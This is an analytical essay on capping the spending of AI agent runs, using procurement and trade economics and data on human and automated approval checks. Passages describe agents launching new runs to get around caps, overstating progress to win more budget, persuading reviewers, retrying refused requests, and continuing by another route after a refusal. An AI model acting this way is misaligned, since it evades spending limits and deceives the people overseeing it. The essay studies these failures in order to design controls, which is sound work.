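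A record of agent runs has gaps that the kernel's record doesn't have. The enforcer can detect when scheduling software retries a job or a new run opens an old run's files, but not when a user reads yesterday's notes and types the important parts into a new request. The record can also link separate tasks. For example, if 30 colleagues use one report on battery recycling as background for their own work, all their runs descend from that report.

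### Who may start the next run

A company can also require someone to approve each continuation. The approver should see the total spent on the task so far, because a request for another $10 looks harmless to someone who doesn't know that $90 has already been spent. The approver should also ask what will be different this time, since two stops in a row suggest a problem with the task itself.

Approval also costs money. Carril estimates that the stricter US procedure costs the two sides an average of $12,800 per contract. When the higher threshold made more contracts eligible for the simpler procedure, cost overruns on those contracts fell by 32% and delays by 7%, although some of that may reflect differences in which contracts went ahead. In his model, the best threshold is $345,000. The government has since raised the actual threshold from $250,000 to $350,000 (Federal Register, 2025). If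 a colleague who earns $60 an hour spends 15 minutes on a request for another $10 agent run, the approval costs the company $15, more than the run itself. It is cheaper to let users continue without approval up to a total of perhaps $50 for the task and require approval after that. If approvers agree to every request, the soft budget constraint returns, with budgets extended between runs instead of during them.

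Agents should not normally be able to start new runs. A sub-agent spends from its parent's budget, but a separate run comes with its own cap, so an agent that could launch runs could give its task more money without raising the limit. The operator can prevent this by withholding the credentials that launch or schedule runs. This is less convenient, because the agent can no longer schedule next week's report by itself, but it could put the request in a queue for a person to approve. Even without the credentials, an agent can still end its answer with a suggestion to continue, which a busy user may accept without much thought.

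### What counts as the same task

Adding up usage by task requires deciding which runs belong to the same task, and often there is no right answer. A year of weekly sales reports might be one task or 52. Comparing recycling rules in five countries is one task to the manager who requested it, but might be five to the employees who each check one country. A user who corrects a mistake in her request and runs it again may be finishing the old task or starting a new one.

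Comparing the wording of requests doesn't show whether one is new work or part of an earlier task. The 52 sales reports would have nearly identical instructions, though each is legitimate new work, while two halves of one project might have no words in common. The Czech figures suggest that vague work makes the problem worse. Bunching was greater for construction and services than for goods, which Palguta and Pertold, in their draft, attribute to the difficulty of specifying what construction and service contracts cover. Much of what people ask agents to do is at least as hard to specify.

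An enforcer has to allow or refuse a run within a fraction of a second, so its automatic limits should use things it can count, such as spending per person, per month and across runs recorded as descending from an earlier run. A person can judge afterwards, from the requests and results, whether three runs were really one task. US agencies handle split purchases in much the same way, through audits. A review can't recover the money, so the automatic limits have to be low enough that the company can afford whatever is spent before the review.

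## Fixed limits compared with limits that can be raised after a check

If a colleague can approve a further run, a company could also let her approve more money for the current one, so that nobody has to restart it. Economists have studied when such exceptions are worthwhile, mostly for government spending and trade. Their models don't cover AI agents, but they help to work out how little effort a check must take, and how reliable it must be, for an adjustable limit to work better than a fixed one.

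### A cap with freedom below it

Amador, Werning and Angeletos (2005), in *Commitment vs. Flexibility*, study people who are tempted to overspend but also learn things the rule-setter can't see. In one example, a government knows how useful public services would be this year but always values them more than its citizens do. The citizens could dictate exactly how much it spends, which would ignore what the government knows, or leave it free to overspend. Under a condition on how needs are distributed, the best rule is a spending cap with complete freedom below it.

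In 2013, the economists Attila Ambrus and Georgy Egorov corrected two of the paper's other results. They showed that the best rule can involve deliberately wasting money, for instance by attaching a pointless cost to some choices, in cases where the paper had ruled this out. The corrections don't affect the result about when a cap alone is best.

In a simple example of how the cap works, a task needs some amount from $0 to $100, with every amount equally likely. The spender knows the amount needed but always wants to spend $20 more. Spending e dollars too much or too little causes a loss of e²/100 dollars, so an error of $10 costs $1 and an error of $20 costs $4.

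With a cap of c, a spender who needs less than c − 20 gets everything she wants and causes a $4 loss. Anyone who needs more than that spends exactly c. Averaging over all needs gives a loss of

(1/100) × [4(c − 20) + (20³ + (100 − c)³) / 300].

This is lowest when (100 − c)² = 400, so the best cap is $80. People who reach that cap need between $60 and $100, with an average of $80. A lower cap would cut off too much useful spending, and a higher one would allow too much waste.

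| Rule | Average loss per task |
|---|---|
| Everyone spends exactly $50 | $8.33 |
| Cap of $50 | $5.63 |
| Cap of $80 | $2.93 |
| Cap of $100 | $3.47 |
| No cap | $4.00 |

More complicated rules don't help here. If the rule banned amounts between $30 and $50, people who wanted $35 would drop to $30, but people who wanted $45 would move up to $50. Because losses grow with the square of the error, the extra waste would outweigh the saving. Such a ban can help only if small needs are much more common than slightly larger ones. In this example, the number of tasks would have to fall by more than 5% for each extra dollar of need.

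Many AI tasks don't fit the assumptions behind the $80 figure. The spender in the example always uses her extra $20, but an agent that finishes early leaves its extra budget unspent. The person launching an agent also usually doesn't know how much the task will need. Setting the cap too low may also do much more harm than setting it too high, as in the price migration, where a shortfall of $4 caused about $1,800 of damage. The cap should be higher when a small shortfall would ruin the work.

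The assumption that no task needs more than $100 matters too. Suppose instead that needs follow an exponential distribution, which has no maximum, with an average of $30. People who reach any cap need $10 more on average, so no cap is high enough. If the average need is only $10, the best cap is $10, and everyone spends all of it. The right answer therefore depends heavily on how often a task is very expensive, and someone setting a budget with few past runs knows little about that.

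### Adding a check

Real budgets often allow exceptions. Sales staff, for example, can often give discounts up to a set percentage but need a supervisor's approval for larger ones. Halac and Yared (2016), in *Commitment vs. Flexibility with Costly Verification*, add this possibility to the model. A spender can use any amount up to the cap, or ask for a check that reveals her true need. If the need is large enough, she gets exactly what she needs. They prove that a cap with this exception is the best rule when checks are cheap enough.

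Suppose a check in the earlier example costs k dollars, and only people who need more than t dollars qualify for one. If t is no more than $40, everyone below it wants at least as much as the best cap allows, so they all spend the same amount. The best cap is then their average need, t/2. A person who needs t dollars falls t/2 short, which costs (t/2)²/100. Checking her is worthwhile if this is more than k, which gives

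t = 20√k and a cap of 10√k.

| Cost of a check | Best cap | Need that qualifies for a check | Share of tasks checked | Average loss, including checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0.25 | $5 | Over $10 | 90% | $0.23 |
| $1 | $10 | Over $20 | 80% | $0.87 |
| $2.25 | $15 | Over $30 | 70% | $1.80 |
| Over $4 | $80 | None | 0% | $2.93 |

Checking a task is worthwhile when it costs less than $4, because that is how much the spender's wish to overspend by $20 costs when nobody checks her. If she wanted to overspend by b dollars instead, the best fixed cap would be 100 − b dollars, and checks would be worthwhile up to a price of b²/100 dollars, as long as b is no more than 50. If she wanted to overspend by $40, for example, a check would be worth up to $16.

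When checks are cheap, the best rule has the company check most tasks and leave spenders little freedom. The company also has to refuse some honest requests. With a $1 check and a $10 cap, a person who needs $15 gets only $10, because the $5 shortfall costs 25 cents, less than the check. If the company raised the cap whenever a check confirmed a need, everyone who needed more than $10 would ask. Halac and Yared suggest that a budget setter who can't commit to refusing may want to make it harder for the spender to ask. For example, an employee might have to write a short justification.

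When checks cost more, they find that it is sometimes best to check only medium-sized needs, not the largest. But the budget setter would then have to promise some people more than the check shows they need, or those people wouldn't agree to be checked. Few managers could keep such a promise. If the budget setter can't keep it, a cap with a verified exception is again the best rule whenever checks are worth using.

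### Tariffs with an escape clause

World Trade Organization (WTO) rules include a limit that can be raised after a check. Members agree on a maximum tariff for most products and can charge less whenever they like. To exceed the maximum, a government has to investigate and show that imports have seriously harmed a domestic industry or are likely to. Beshkar and Bond (2017), in *Cap and Escape in Trade Agreements*, model this as a cap with a costly check.

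Governments mostly rely on headroom, keeping tariffs below the agreed maximum, rather than on exceptions. Beshkar and Bond counted each country's products separately and found that, across 106 members in 2007, 54% of products had tariffs below the maximum. Between 1995 and 2010, governments began proceedings for safeguards, one of the main kinds of exception, on only 0.4% of products, and adopted safeguards on fewer than half of those.

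In the model, countries with more power over world prices have lower tariff caps and use exceptions more often, because they gain more by raising tariffs at other countries' expense. The WTO data fit both predictions. Beshkar and Bond also predict that cheaper checks lead to lower caps. They cite a study which found that countries with antidumping laws had agreed to lower caps, and such laws probably make checks cheaper. These findings are only correlations, and countries with antidumping laws may differ in other ways.

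The comparison suggests giving agents a low cap with checks when their users are employees whose company pays the whole bill, and a higher cap with fewer checks when teams pay for their own agents. It also suggests that a budget setter who can allow a verified exception has less reason to pad the original cap. Exceptions may therefore leave less money to waste on ordinary runs, despite the common worry that they make limits looser.

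### What a check on an agent would consist of

If the battery-recycling agent reaches its $10 cap and asks for another $5, a reviewer needs to know what the agent has finished, what the rest will probably cost and whether the result is worth that much. The enforcer's records show how the agent spent the first $10. The saved files show how many countries it has covered. The reviewer can roughly estimate the remaining cost from similar past runs.

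The agent's own account is the weakest evidence for deciding whether to raise a limit. Agents often report unfinished reviews as complete and usually underestimate how much more budget they need. If training rewarded finished tasks, it may also have taught the agent to sound confident when that would get it more budget.

One remedy is to hide the agent's explanations from the reviewer. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an automated check in which a second model reviews risky actions before they happen. The second model receives the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations or the results its tools returned. Anthropic removed the explanations so that the agent couldn't talk the reviewer into a bad decision, and found that including the explanations and tool results made the check less accurate.

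The check wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions and missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone further than the user wanted. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewing model identified the danger but wrongly judged that the user had agreed to it. A budget reviewer could make the same mistake by treating "keep going until it's thorough" as permission to spend another $5.

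An automated check is much cheaper than a human one. At the prices used earlier, a model can read 20,000 tokens of records for 6 cents. Four minutes of a colleague's time at $60 an hour costs $4, which is the most that a check is worth in the example. For small budgets, human review is therefore worth its cost only if it is very quick, and quick reviews are often careless.

### How often people approve

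Nobody seems to have published figures on how often people approve an agent's request for more money. The best available data cover requests to run commands. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of these requests. Most of the commands are harmless, so approving them isn't necessarily careless.

A better test is whether people notice a dangerous request. A research company gave coding work to 1,053 paid testers and replaced one ordinary request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers caught 13.6% of these commands, while Anthropic's automated check caught 89%. The testers' catch rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests.

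The difference in these results is too large to dismiss, even though Anthropic published them to justify replacing human approval with its own product, and the testers had less reason to be careful because they weren't working on their own code. The difference also fits the findings of *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), which studied 290 reports of problems with agents and files. Weak user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, users had turned on automatic approval, and in 31, the request didn't make clear what the command would do.

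People may approve requests for reasons other than trust. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) suggests that software workers who approve repeatedly may be tired, short of time or acting out of habit. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) hypothesizes that people would review requests more closely if each one previewed the action's effects, but its researchers have not yet tested this.

Users may look more closely at requests for money than at requests for permission because they are rarer. An agent might ask for permission a hundred times in a session but reach its cap only once. Claude Code users reject 39% of agents' proposed plans, and a request for another $5 is more like a plan than a single command. If the agent lists the work it has finished and estimates the remaining cost, the user has a basis for deciding.

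The earlier example gives a sense of how reliable a check needs to be. Suppose everyone claims $20 more than she needs. The checker discovers the true need with probability q, and otherwise grants the whole claim. If every task gets a check costing k, the average loss is

4(1 − q) + k.

A limit that can be raised after a check beats the fixed $80 cap only if q, the chance that the check reveals the truth, is greater than (k + 1.07)/4, where k is the cost of the check in dollars. A free check therefore has to reveal the truth at least 27% of the time, and a $1 check at least 52% of the time. A reviewer as inattentive as the testers would do worse than the fixed cap. One as reliable as the automated check would do better if each check cost no more than about $2.50. Inflated budgets may be harder to spot than dangerous commands, so neither catch rate can be applied directly to budget requests.

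### Five intermediate designs

A company can choose a cap that falls between one that never changes and one that anybody can raise. To tell whether a design still fixes the budget, the budget setter can ask whether the most a run could spend is known at launch and whether anyone can raise that amount before the run ends.

| Design | Does it keep the promise? |
|---|---|
| Pause and ask | No |
| Contingency approved beforehand | Yes, if the extra money is part of the original cap |
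| Money released in stages | Yes, if the stages add up to the original cap |
| Approval by a second person | No, although the person who launched the run can't raise the cap alone |
| Raises that take effect after a delay | Only if the run has to end before the delay does |

**Pause and ask** makes the best use of what people learn during the run. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) surveys current designs, including one from LangChain that lets a reviewer edit a request as well as approve or reject it. If an agent requested $5 more, for example, the reviewer could grant $2. But the run's total cost depends on how many times she agrees, and if she always agrees, the soft budget constraint returns.

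**A contingency approved beforehand** might give the recycling agent $10 at launch and another $5 if it has saved complete notes on at least four of the five countries by the time the $10 runs out. The true cap is $15, known from the start. Software has to test the condition using evidence the agent can't fake. Checking that four files exist isn't enough, because the agent could fill them with nonsense. The condition may also turn out to be the wrong one. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) cites earlier research finding that permissions set in advance may not suit the situation in which they later apply.

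**Releasing money in stages** limits the loss from stuck runs. In the $100 task from earlier, 5% of runs got stuck and wasted the whole $51 cap. If a test at $10 identified every stuck run, each would waste only $10, saving about $2 per run on average across all runs. But a good run that has reached $10 is still worth nearly $90 more than it will cost to finish, so the saving disappears if the test wrongly stops more than about two runs in 100. Staged release therefore suits work with reliable tests, such as converting a database in batches, better than open-ended research.

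Approval by a second person guards against escalation of commitment, but a colleague who receives dozens of requests may start approving them automatically. Unless she decides before launch, the budget can still be raised while the task is running, though with a better check.

**A delay** gives people time to reconsider. Amador and colleagues show that locking savings until a later period can work as well as the best spending rule, because people can't reach the money while the temptation lasts. If an agent's run must end within two hours, a 24-hour delay on budget increases keeps its budget fixed. If the run can pause at its cap and wait until the next day, the delay only postpones the increase.

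Under all five designs, granting new permissions calls for more caution than granting more money. Another $5 lets the agent spend at most $5 more, although it could also do further damage with permissions it already has. A new permission to delete files has no built-in limit on how much the agent can delete.

### The case for never raising the cap

A reliable, cheap check beats a fixed cap in the economic model, but the model assumes that the spender can't fool the check. An agent may be able to get a bad request approved by asking repeatedly. If a reviewer wrongly approves 11% of bad requests and each decision is independent, an agent has a 30% chance of at least one approval in three attempts and a 69% chance in ten. Anthropic's automated check stops after three refusals in a row or 20 in a session and hands the decision to a person. A budget check would need a similar limit on refusals.

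Refusing a request doesn't always stop the agent. One person interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* had refused several permission requests, but the agent continued by another route, and the interviewee couldn't tell whether it was still staying within the intended boundary. With a fixed budget, neither the agent nor an attacker who takes control of it can get more money by writing a convincing request, because nobody can raise the limit during the task.

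A fixed cap also protects people who aren't present while the agent works. If a company tells a customer that an agent can spend no more than $50 of her money, she can rely on that figure as long as she trusts the software. If a reviewer can raise the cap, she also has to trust the reviewer, without knowing who that is or how tired they are.

A fixed cap can waste a valuable run by stopping it a dollar short of finishing. The case for a fixed cap is weakest when the task poses no risk to others and the user is paying, because she has no reason to spend more than the work is worth.

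### When stopping is more dangerous

The most serious objection to fixed limits is that some tasks are dangerous to interrupt. Suppose an agent is responding to a break-in on a hospital's network at three in the morning, and it has disconnected half the infected computers when it reaches its $50 limit. If it stops, the attacker may reach more computers, including some that doctors need to treat patients.

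Even a small chance that a fixed cap will stop an agent during an emergency can outweigh the cap's savings. If one run in 10,000 reaches its cap during an emergency and the interruption causes $1 million of damage, the average cost is $100 per run, twice the cap. For the battery-recycling agent, this risk is practically zero, so this objection to fixed caps applies to some tasks much more than others.

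The hospital can still be protected under a fixed budget, because the limit applies to one run and a person could start another immediately or take over the work. That helps only if someone is awake and can act before the damage is done. A closing reserve can be enough to leave the network in a safe state, but not to finish a long response.

The hospital could also set aside emergency money before launch, such as $500 that the enforcer releases if a separate security system confirms an attack. The total would still be fixed at $550. The agent shouldn't be able to trigger the release itself, because a malfunctioning agent might mistake an ordinary problem for an emergency and an attacker could falsely claim one.

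Germany's limit on government borrowing has a similar exception. Halac and Yared recount that before 2010, the government could exceed the limit during a "distortion of the macroeconomic equilibrium", which is hard to define. The newer clause covers natural disasters and unusual emergencies that are outside the government's control and seriously affect its finances. Parliament must approve its use and a plan to pay down the extra debt. A hospital can't wait for a vote, but it can define the emergency narrowly, have a system other than the agent confirm it, and review the spending afterwards.

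Some emergencies will still require more spending than any amount chosen beforehand. If people could die because the agent stops and nobody can take over in time, a spending cap shouldn't stop it. The hospital could use a spending alert instead of a cap and keep fixed limits on permissions, so that the agent can continue disconnecting infected computers but can't delete patient records.
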